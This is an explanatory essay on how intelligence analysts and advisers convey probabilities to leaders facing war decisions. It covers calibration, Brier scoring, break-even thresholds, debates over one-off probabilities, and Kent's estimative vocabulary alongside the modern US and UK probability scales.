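# Communicating Probabilities and Uncertainty to Leaders in War Decisions

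## Basic concepts: probability, confidence and the decision to act

Before a government goes to war, launches a raid or responds to an opponent's move in a nuclear crisis, its analysts, officers and advisers try to tell the leader how likely the various outcomes are. They can rarely calculate these probabilities the way an insurer calculates the risk of fire from past fires, because there is no record of the same army invading the same country many times. They give the leader a judgment instead. Specialists call it an estimative probability, which is a statement, in words ("probably") or numbers ("65 percent"), of how likely something is when the figure can't be calculated from past frequencies.

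Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, opened the modern debate in 1964 with an article on the words analysts use for odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) still considered the debate unresolved in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. Part of the difficulty is that a bad outcome can result from either a poor judgment or a sound one that reached the leader in altered form.

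### How an estimate reaches a leader

The American route is long and well documented. It starts with collectors, such as the case officers who run human sources. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) describes how a source's report moves up from there. The case officer decides whether to write it up, reviewers at the agency choose what to pass to the analysts, and the analysts choose what to use. The analysts' colleagues and superiors then vet the resulting papers, some of which feed into a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies.

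People leave out material at every step, and they tend to leave out whatever looks unreliable or surprising, however much it would matter if true. In 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a warning from his Peruvian colleague that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. The Navy traced the story to the Peruvian's cook and discarded it. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that nobody should have raised the alarm on a cook's word, but they object that if officials routinely discard such reports, nobody can notice when several of them agree.

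Serious rewording begins with the joint estimate. The National Intelligence Council, an analytical body under the Director of National Intelligence, circulates the questions, and analysts write a draft. Representatives of the agencies then go through the full text line by line, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The agency heads and the Director consider it last, before it goes to the president. John McLaughlin, who ran this process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission staff that negotiation watered down the judgments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011). Policymakers can also hear a different view after an estimate is approved. Robert Gates, who held McLaughlin's post in the 1980s, wrote that his boss, William Casey, had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and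 then given policymakers his own view separately.

National intelligence estimates don't give the odds that an American operation will succeed, because they cover foreign developments and have traditionally excluded US plans. Those odds come from commanders and their planning staffs, who send them up through the defense secretary and the senior military adviser. This separation can mislead leaders. In late 1990 an intelligence assessment predicted that the coming war against Iraq would last at least six months, with many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely on that basis, but the ground fighting ended within days. According to a CIA study, a former staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee said the committee had never received an assessment comparing American and Iraqi forces, or even learned that stealth aircraft would take part.

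Advisers close to the leader then reword both streams again, condensing them into a page or a few spoken sentences, and this is often the only version the leader hears. Joint assessment has also weakened recently. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025 and has since resumed on some of them. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *Exclusive-Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, had reported in June that the CIA no longer regularly contributed to some assessments, including those on Iran, where American forces had been fighting since February. Without a joint text, the advisers or the president must reconcile the agencies' views.

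### Likelihood, belief and confidence

In a hypothetical case, a leader is considering an airstrike on a depot where analysts think an enemy keeps its missiles. The strike succeeds if it destroys the missiles and fails if they survive or were never there.

*Likelihood* is how probable someone judges the event itself to be: "the strike has a 65 percent chance of destroying the missiles."

A figure like that is a *subjective probability*, a person's degree of belief in a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Two officers can study the same photographs and arrive at 60 and 75 percent without either having miscounted anything. Friedman and Zeckhauser use a thought experiment to show how such a belief can be measured. An officer chooses between two bets for the same prize. She wins the first if the strike succeeds, and the second if she draws a red marble from an urn in which 60 of the 100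 marbles are red. If she prefers the urn, her belief that the strike will succeed is at most 60 percent. The share of red marbles at which she no longer cares which bet she takes is her subjective probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser do not propose that agencies run such bets, only that a belief based on ambiguous evidence can still be expressed as a number.

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines *analytic confidence* as the soundness and stability of the foundations for a likelihood judgment, meaning the evidence and reasoning behind it. British analysts rate it low, moderate or high. An analyst might put the chance that a depot holds missiles at 70 percent with low confidence, because the only source is one defector. High confidence does not mean a high probability, since anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent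 chance of landing heads. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing them. The distinction matters most to a leader who could wait for more intelligence, because a 70 percent estimate made with low confidence may change a lot within a week.

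A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. Suppose air forces have struck 40 depots of this type and destroyed the contents of 22. The base rate of success is 55 percent, and a planner who estimates a 90 percent chance of success for the next strike should be able to explain why that strike is so different.

### Calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score

A general who gives a battle a 70 percent chance of victory and then loses it may have judged badly or been unlucky, and we cannot tell which from one battle. We need to compare many such estimates with their outcomes. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, generals' 70 percent estimates are well calibrated if the generals win about 70 percent of those battles.

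*Overconfidence* is stating probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than the outcomes justify, as when officers call ten operations 90 percent safe and four of them go wrong. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found overconfidence among nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements about military, political and economic affairs were true. When they said 90 percent, the statements were true 58 percent of the time. These were quick survey answers, so they measure intuition, which is often what a leader in a hurry hears, and not an agency's finished work. Finished work can err the other way. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whose study Friedman cites, examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident.

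The usual measure for comparing forecasters is the *Brier score*. The score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent, which claims no knowledge either way, scores 0.25 every time.

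The Brier score squares errors so that analysts do best by reporting the probability they believe. Intelligence writers often talk of an analyst's "batting average", but Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this rewards analysts for overstating their certainty. In their example, an analyst in 2012 believes that Syria's ruler has a 60 percent chance of staying in power through the year. If she earns one point for a correct flat prediction, predicting that he will stay earns her 0.6 points on average. If she instead reports 60 and 40 percent and earns points in proportion to the figure she gave the true outcome, she averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest 60 percent averages 0.24 and a false certainty averages 0.40.

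The score also penalizes overconfidence. If a staff officer can pick out operations that succeed 70 percent of the time and says 70 percent, his score averages 0.21, better than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50 percent. If he says 90 percent about the same operations, his score averages 0.25, no better than if he knew nothing about them. Something similar happened in Friedman's survey. The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25, and 96 percent would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

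### The break-even probability

A perfectly calibrated estimate still does not tell a leader what to do. For that the leader needs to know how good success would be and how bad failure would be, each compared with not acting. Call the gain from success G, the loss from failure L and the probability of success p. Not acting counts as zero. Acting brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

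p × G − (1 − p) × L.

Acting is better than not acting when this is above zero, that is, when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (G + L) > L, and so

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. Suppose that, in whatever units the leader uses to compare outcomes, destroying the missiles at the depot is a gain of 20, and a failed strike, with aircrew lost and the enemy provoked, is a loss of 30. Then G = 20, L = 30, and the break-even probability is 30 / 50, or 60 percent.

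Now suppose the briefing paper calls success "likely". On the British government's scale, that word covers about 55 to 75 percent. At 75 percent the strike is worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, and the leader should order it, but at 55 percent it is worth 11 − 13.5 = −2.5, and the leader should not. The analysts have used the word correctly in both cases, so the leader cannot decide from the word alone.

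Friedman and Zeckhauser would reply that when nothing favors one part of a range over another, the range is equivalent to its midpoint for a choice made now. Here the midpoint is 65 percent, which favors the strike by 2.5. This seems right for a leader who has only the analyst's word to go on. But the analyst may well have had a narrower estimate in mind. If it was 57 percent, a leader who relied on the midpoint would order a strike that the analyst's own estimate would have ruled out.

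The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If failure meant a loss of only 10, a one-in-three chance of success would be enough to act. If failure risked a wider war and meant a loss of 180, the leader would need a 90 percent chance. So two leaders can hear the same accurate estimate and reasonably choose differently.

### Whose number is whose

The adviser estimates the probability, and the leader sets G and L because the leader answers for what the country wants and what it will risk. Official practice is similar. ODNI forbids analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgments, and the Congressional Research Service says that weighing national interests is outside the intelligence agencies' mandate.

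The reason for this is practical as well as constitutional. Suppose an adviser believes the strike has a 65 percent chance of success but reports 55 because he dreads a failure. The leader has already included the lost aircrew in the 30, so he now counts the harm of failure twice and turns down a strike that was worth making on his own values. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that caution lowers the stated odds of a hoped-for success but raises the stated odds of a feared attack, so a leader cannot correct a shaded number without knowing what the adviser was afraid of. They advise applying risk aversion when valuing the outcomes and leaving it out of the odds.

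Pressure to raise an estimate does similar damage. Suppose the staff's honest estimate is that a strike has a 45 percent chance of success, but a leader who badly wants the strike presses them until they report 70 percent. The staff then plan for a 30 percent chance of failure when they should plan for 55 percent, and they are likely to prepare too little for rescue and for defense against retaliation. The leader may not have needed the higher figure. If destroying the missiles is worth 45 to the leader rather than 20, the threshold for striking is 30 / 75, or 40 percent, and the honest estimate already exceeds it. In that case, the leader only needed to state plainly how much they wanted the result.

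When nobody states how likely a threat is, leaders can end up acting on fear of its consequences instead. The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq stated that the country had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but gave no probability for that claim. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that policymakers already knew how grave such weapons would be but lacked a sense of how likely it was that the programs existed.

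Even with this division of labor, advisers have to tell the leader about consequences, such as how many aircrew a failed strike might lose and how the enemy might retaliate. These are also estimates, and advisers should say how likely each outcome is. The leader has to say what would count as success, because the probability that planners estimate depends on whether, for example, destroying half the missiles would be enough.

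## Whether a one-off war decision can be given a probability

A leader needs a probability to use the break-even rule, but some philosophers and economists deny that a single war can have one. If they are right, advisers have no probability to report, whether they say "likely" or "65 percent."

### The case against a number

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions. A 50 percent chance of heads means that about half of a long series of tosses come up heads, which anyone can check by tossing the coin. An invasion happens only once, so if it is given a 70 percent chance of success, nothing anyone observes afterwards could show that 70 was right and 40 wrong. Richard von Mises, the mathematician who gave this view its best-known form in the 1920s, held that even the probability that one particular man will die next year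 has no meaning, because an insurer's death rate for forty-year-old men describes the group and not any one member.

*Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (Knight, 1921) makes a related distinction in economics between risk, where people can measure the probabilities of outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. A firm can insure against risk, so risk becomes an ordinary business cost. Knight argued that profit is the reward for bearing uncertainty that nobody can price.

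Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the idea explicitly to war. He did not consider roulette uncertain in his sense, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote that science offers no grounds for calculating a probability in such cases. We cannot determine from the outbreak of war in September 1939 what probability he should have given in February 1937.

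In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call this condition radical uncertainty, apply the argument to modern briefings. They worry that a percentage can hide ignorance, and they cite President Obama's complaint that the odds he heard before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound "disguised uncertainty". They argue that a leader who calls a decision fifty-fifty may mean only that he must decide without knowing.

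### What war adds to the objection

Even someone who accepts probabilities for single events has to choose which past cases to compare them with. In the depot example from the previous section, air forces had destroyed the contents of 22 out of 40 similar depots. Suppose that 30 of those depots stood above ground, and the strikes destroyed 20 of them, or 67 percent. The other ten were buried, and the strikes destroyed two, or 20 percent. The new target is half buried, and the leader can't tell from the record which group it belongs with. With a break-even probability of 60 percent, the leader should strike if it belongs with the above-ground depots and hold back if it belongs with the buried ones.

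Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, faced the same problem when they counted how often countries openly become nuclear powers. They had asked forecasters about 21 plausible candidates in 1988 and in 1997. Five of the 42 questions ended in a change within 25 years, a base rate of 12 percent. If each list had covered all of the world's roughly 200 states, the same five changes would have given a base rate of about 1 percent.

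Unlike dice, an enemy also reacts. If he sees tanker aircraft gathering, he can move the missiles, and if he learns that the attacker thinks a site is an easy target, he has a reason to defend it. The chance of success therefore depends partly on what the enemy believes about the attacker's plans, so the success rate of past strikes on unsuspecting enemies may be a poor guide.

Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, called outcomes that nobody had listed "unknown unknowns" at a press briefing in February 2002, after a question about Iraq's links to terrorism. He declined to say whether the intelligence on terrorism and Iraqi weapons belonged in that category. Kay and King think the phrase was a good one, but they blame what went wrong in Iraq on officials' failure to challenge the prevailing story, not on unknown unknowns. That qualification seems important, because an outcome missing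 from the briefing is often one that somebody could have listed.

Iraq also shows that a forecast of success can't be checked against the outcome unless someone defines success. American forces quickly reached Baghdad and toppled Saddam Hussein, but Kay and King judge the operation a comprehensive failure of intelligence, judgment and contingency planning. A planner who had given the invasion a 90 percent chance of "success" could have claimed to be right, and critics could have called the same forecast badly wrong.

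Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test" for whether a question is precise enough to forecast: a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will the invasion succeed?" fails because it doesn't define success. Rewording it as "Will our forces control the capital on 1 May?" brings it close to passing, though someone must still define "control".

### Belief, bets and the urn

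The main reply to the frequency view is that probabilities are subjective, meaning that they describe a person's beliefs. Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti did so independently shortly afterwards. On this view, the officer can give the strike a probability even if it happens only once.

A person's degree of belief can be measured by the bets she would accept. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the strike succeeds and nothing if it fails. An officer who would pay up to 60 for it believes the strike has a 60 percent chance of success. De Finetti showed why such beliefs must obey the ordinary rules of probability. If the officer would also pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 when the strike fails, someone can sell her both for 120. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 whatever happens. To avoid such a guaranteed loss, her prices for the two tickets must add up to 100.

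Leonard Savage extended this in 1954 from bets to choices in general. He listed conditions that a consistent person's choices should meet. One is that a leader who would order the strike if they knew the depot was guarded, and also if they knew it was unguarded, should order it without knowing which. He proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had assigned one probability to each possibility and one value to each outcome, and picked the option with the highest average value.

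Friedman and Zeckhauser's urn of marbles, described in the previous section, turns this theory into a procedure. An officer who can say which bet she prefers each time the questioner changes the mix of marbles has given a probability for the strike, even if she insists that she can't.

Friedman and Zeckhauser go further and argue that analysts who avoid stating a probability still imply one. The leader in the depot case stands to gain 20 or lose 30. If he orders the strike, he acts as though its chance of success were at least 60 percent, and if he declines, as though it were at most 60 percent. If an adviser refuses to give a figure, the leader has to supply one himself, usually with less knowledge of the evidence.

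The sceptics concede much of this. Knight accepted, with some reservations, that people treat an estimate about a single case much as they treat any other odds. Keynes wrote that the need to act compels us to behave as if we had multiplied each possible gain or loss by its probability and added up the results, but he complained that we do this to save face. He thought that in practice we assume the present will continue, trust prevailing opinion and copy others, and that judgments formed this way can change suddenly and violently. Advisers who all give the same estimate, such as 70 percent, may therefore only be copying one another.

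The argument from choice also has a gap. A decision to strike shows only that the leader acted as though the chance were at least 60 percent, which fits 61 percent and 95 percent equally well. Comparing the strike with an urn narrows the range only if the officer can always say which bet she prefers, and Savage assumed that she can. She might have no preference between the strike and an urn with 50 red marbles, and still have none when the urn holds 70. If someone forces her to choose, her choice may be close to arbitrary.

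A sincere probability may still not be useful. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote the statistician Frank Lad, who holds that a person's answer can be correct only in the sense of being honest. By that standard, two officers could give the same event probabilities of 30 and 90 percent and both be correct. A leader needs to know which officer to believe, and that requires comparing people's stated beliefs with what happens.

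### Scoring unique events in bulk

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) measured the accuracy of forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts assigned probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, using nine values from 0/10 to 10/10. The finished reports left these numbers out.

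The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of those, 1,943 had a numerical probability. Two outside experts checked what had happened and could clearly determine the outcome for 1,562 of them. They agreed on 90 percent of a sample of 50 that both coded. After excluding forecasts by teams and cases with missing data, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts to score.

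The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points on average. Mandel and Barnes cut this to 4.6 points by moving most forecasts one step towards certainty, for example from 75 to 90 percent. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

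This partly answers the frequency objection on its own terms. Although no series of identical wars exists, the forecasts that one office has labeled 75 percent do form a series, and anyone can count how many came true. A new forecast with that label joins the series much as a forty-year-old man joins the insurer's table. A leader can use the count to judge how far to trust the label, but not to tell how this particular case will end.

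The analysts' accuracy doesn't seem to be mainly due to easy questions. Some forecasts may have been easy, such as the one that two countries were very unlikely to launch an offensive war within six months, since most countries don't start a war in most six-month periods. But Mandel and Barnes had experts rate each forecast for difficulty, and the analysts still separated events from non-events well on the harder ones, scoring 0.913 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.966 on the easier ones. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers translated verbal probabilities into numbers for 2,013 forecasts. They again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the results.

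Vagueness is harder to fix. For about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, the experts could not clearly tell whether the event had happened, usually because the analyst had defined it too vaguely. When Mandel and Barnes gave these cases partial scores, the average Brier score rose only to 0.090.

American results are less encouraging. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes two smaller studies. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found them quite overconfident at first, though they improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts on a range of subjects and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall. The analysts had expressed probabilities in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked experienced readers to infer percentages,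 and some of the error may come from the readers' interpretations. The readers inferred a probability of around 70 percent for 24 events, of which only eight happened.

These studies all concern intelligence analysts, who forecast foreign developments. A leader considering a raid also needs planners to estimate the odds that their own side will succeed, and the analysts' good record is little evidence that those estimates are accurate. Military and civilian officials were badly overconfident in the quick survey answers described in the previous section. Advisers can score probabilities for unique events, but how much a leader can rely on a given probability depends on who gave it and whether anyone has checked that person's earlier ones.

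### Where scoring stops helping

If nobody thinks of an outcome, there is no forecast of it to score. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that analysts often cannot list all the possible answers to a question, and they exclude such cases from their argument. An adviser can reserve some probability for "something else" and, over many cases, check how often unlisted outcomes occur. But the decision also depends on how bad the unlisted outcome would be, and no one has described it. Suppose the adviser gives the depot strike a 65 percent chance of success, a 25 percent chance of ordinary failure and a 10 percent chance of something not on the list. Success is valued at 20 and ordinary failure at −30. If the unlisted outcome is also valued at −30, the strike is worth 13 − 7.5 − 3 = 2.5. If it is valued at −100, the strike is worth 13 − 7.5 − 10 = −4.5.

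The Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, but the consequences of a war can take decades to appear. Few older forecasts can be used to measure accuracy over such long periods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge, and that for others the data needed to check them are secret, unreliable or no longer collected.

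The forecasts collected by Tetlock and colleagues are an exception. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about secessions and border changes, and in 2022 they scored the answers. Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders they did no better (0.097 against 0.092), and error grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as it did on nuclear weapons. On both topics, specialists still beat a rule that gave the true rate of change for each period, a rate nobody could have known in advance.

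That is more than a strict sceptic would predict, but the evidence is thin. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were proliferation specialists. The probability scale moved in steps of 10 points, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and wars are not slow-moving. The specialists' advantage grew when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred.

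Risks also grow over time, by more than people tend to expect. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 5 percent monthly chance that an enemy widens a war comes to 46 percent over a year. A leader who hears only the monthly figure may think the war is fairly safe.

Estimates of what an action would achieve are hardest to score when the leader rejects the action. If planners give a strike a 40 percent chance of success and the leader calls it off, nobody will ever learn whether it would have succeeded. The planners' record then covers only operations that leaders approved, so a habit of underrating good plans could go unnoticed. Mandel and Barnes had the same trouble with forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15 percent of the judgments, and left them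 unscored.

Researchers have tried to get around this by using simulated worlds, which they can run more than once. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, wanted to improve analysts' judgments of how events would have gone if someone had acted differently, so it had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested AI forecasters using Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilizations. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and played the altered copy forward. They could then score forecasts about the altered world against what happened in it.

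Across 30 AI models, those that forecast better in the game's unaltered worlds also tended to do better on real-world questions. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.43, and it doesn't cover the "what if" questions. In war, it matters most to predict opponents who adapt as people do. Lee and colleagues caution that skill at predicting the game's computer players, which follow fixed rules, may not carry over to such opponents.

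### Ranges of probability and robust plans

An adviser who thinks a single number would misstate her belief can give a range instead. If the officer can't choose between the strike and an urn with anywhere from 50 to 70 red marbles, theories of imprecise probability represent her belief as the whole interval, with no point inside it more correct than the others. A range describes thin evidence more faithfully than a single number does, but hers, like the word "likely" in the depot example, includes probabilities above and below break-even, so it can't settle the choice.

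The theory therefore needs an extra rule. Under a cautious rule, the leader judges each option by its worst value across the range. At 50 percent the strike is worth −5, so the leader holds back, and would still hold back if the top of the range were 95 percent. When the evidence is vague, this rule nearly always favors the option the leader treats as safe, even though doing nothing in a crisis may not be safe.

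Friedman and Zeckhauser think such caution is a mistake, and they cite a puzzle by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another holds red and black in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn when drawing red wins, which suggests they think red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown one. But they also prefer the known urn when drawing black wins, and red and black can't both be below 50 percent. Defenders of ranges answer that people choose this way because they dislike betting when they know so little, not because they think either color is less likely. That describes people well, but it means they will pay to avoid the unknown urn even when it is no worse a bet.

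In robust planning, planners look for an option that does tolerably well across many futures, and ask how likely success is only where the answer would change the choice. Suppose the leader could delay the depot strike to put rescue teams and air defenses in place. The preparations cut the gain from success from 20 to 14, and the loss from failure from 30 to 10. The average value of each option is then as follows.

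| Chance of success | Strike at once | Prepare, then strike | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −7.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 15.0 | 11.6 | 0 |

The prepared strike is the best option when the probability is between about 42 and 77 percent. Advisers who disagree about whether the probability is 55 or 70 percent can still agree on the strike, so the leader doesn't need them to settle the number.

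Preparing reduces the gain when things go well. If the chance of success was really 90 percent, preparing left the leader 3.4 worse off on average. The delay also gives the enemy time to notice and move the missiles, which could push the chance of success below 42 percent, where it is better not to strike. The planners still relied on probability when they judged that the chance lay between 42 and 77 percent and decided which futures were likely enough to plan for.

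## Choosing between words and numbers

An adviser who has settled on a probability has to express it so that the leader understands it as intended. Most advisers use a word such as "likely", but American intelligence officials found in 1951 that a phrase of this kind can hide a lot of disagreement.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the chances that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Its key sentence called an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) answering that he personally put the odds at around 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had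 taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers were spread between about 20 and 80 percent. This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department had. The office had produced 28 estimates before this one, and the members might only have seemed to agree on those too. When a phrase can mean either 20 or 80 percent, people can sign the same text while disagreeing about whether to expect a war.

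### Kent's table and the poets

Kent set out to fix the vocabulary with Max Foster, a lawyer on the board. Their first rule was that nobody should modify the word "possible", because adding "serious" or "distinct" hints at odds without stating them. The word alone doesn't indicate odds either, since it is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, even a very weak one. Kent wanted to keep it for important events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate, as a signal to make contingency plans.

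For everything else, they drew up a table. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. On the second try, they started from the numbers and used only five phrases.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
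| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

One small flaw in the table was that it had no phrase for 15 percent. Kent was also slightly inconsistent in using it. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table puts at 30 percent, but in a note to readers he explained "unlikely" as a chance of about one in four. A more serious problem is that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, and an analyst who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than he means to. Kent saw this problem, but his only remedy was to use more words.

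Some colleagues liked the table enough to paste it on their office walls, and a few wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or never bothered to learn what it was about. The serious resistance came from people Kent called "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds the writer could not defend if he had to state them. One poet accused Kent of being no mathematician and of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision.

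Kent thought this attitude defeatist, but he conceded one of the poets' arguments, though he deplored its truth. They argued that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully an analyst chooses the word.

Foster soon left, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. By 1964 he thought a printed table would have been impractical, because writers needed synonyms, new ones kept appearing, and nobody would reject a phrase that the director of central intelligence had written in by hand. The mathematicians didn't agree among themselves either. Photo interpreters used "possible" roughly as Kent used "probable", and "probable" roughly as he used "almost certain".

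### The official scales today

American agencies kept experimenting. According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976 and then stopped, and in 1984 a committee on weapons intelligence drew up its own table of phrases and numerical ranges. The US and British governments now both publish a probability yardstick, an official table that assigns a percentage range to each phrase. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards ODNI issued in 2015, and the British one dates from March 2025.

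| US phrases | US range | British phrase | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
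| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges touch, so an 80 percent judgment could be "likely" or "very likely". The British ranges leave six gaps of about five points each, which together cover nearly a third of the scale. An analyst who thinks in steps of five will hardly notice the gaps, because every multiple of five from 5 to 95 has a phrase except 50. A British analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even must choose between "realistic possibility", which is below even, and "likely", which is above it.

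The American and British governments share intelligence, but their scales differ, so they can send different messages about the same judgment. If analysts in both countries estimate a 42 percent chance of an attack, the Americans should write "unlikely" and the British should write "realistic possibility". The British phrase also breaks Kent's first rule, although a reader who has the yardstick can look it up.

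Two later amendments to the American directive concerned analysts' training and the office that hears complaints about bias, and did not change the scale. In July 2026 the directive was still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page, below a notice that the agencies' policies were being reviewed for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' online list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, records amendments to other directives in early 2025 but none to this one.

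A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used the American scale. The writer recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely" as hairsplitting and proposes cutting the scale's seven ranges to four. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that readers can't assume "likely" in an American report means 55 to 80 percent.

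The UK government says its analysts use phrases instead of figures because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent might lead readers to treat a judgment as more precise than it is. Researchers have tested the two claims this argument depends on: that readers understand the phrases roughly as analysts intend, and that figures would mislead them.

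### How readers interpret the phrases

The first large test was a survey by Kent's colleague Wark, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. It drew answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of 41 expressions, respondents chose a percentage in steps of ten or marked that no number applied. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer.

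Sixteen expressions passed, including most of the ones Kent had wanted to keep. Analysts most often put "almost certainly" at 90 percent, "probably" at 75 and "unlikely" at 20, and policy officers gave nearly the same figures. "Possibly" failed, as did "we believe" and "might", which analysts used all the time. "Serious possibility" did worse than any of these. Only 49 percent of analysts gave a figure within 10 points of the most common answer, 60 percent, and most answers ranged from 25 to 95.

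Policy officers generally read phrases as somewhat less probable than analysts did, as the State Department had in 1951. But their most common answer for "serious possibility" was 70 percent, higher than the analysts'. So an analyst can't correct for the phrase by assuming policymakers will read it as less probable than analysts do.

The survey supports the poets less than one might expect. Only one of the 303 respondents thought that no number suited any of the expressions. Wark admits that people who disliked the whole idea probably threw the questionnaire away, but a large group evidently took "probably" to mean something close to 75 percent. But his definition of consensus was loose. Someone who reads "likely" as 60 percent and someone who reads it as 80 percent both count as agreeing that it means 70 percent. In the depot example, where the break-even probability was 60 percent, only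 the person who reads it as 80 percent would have a reason to strike.

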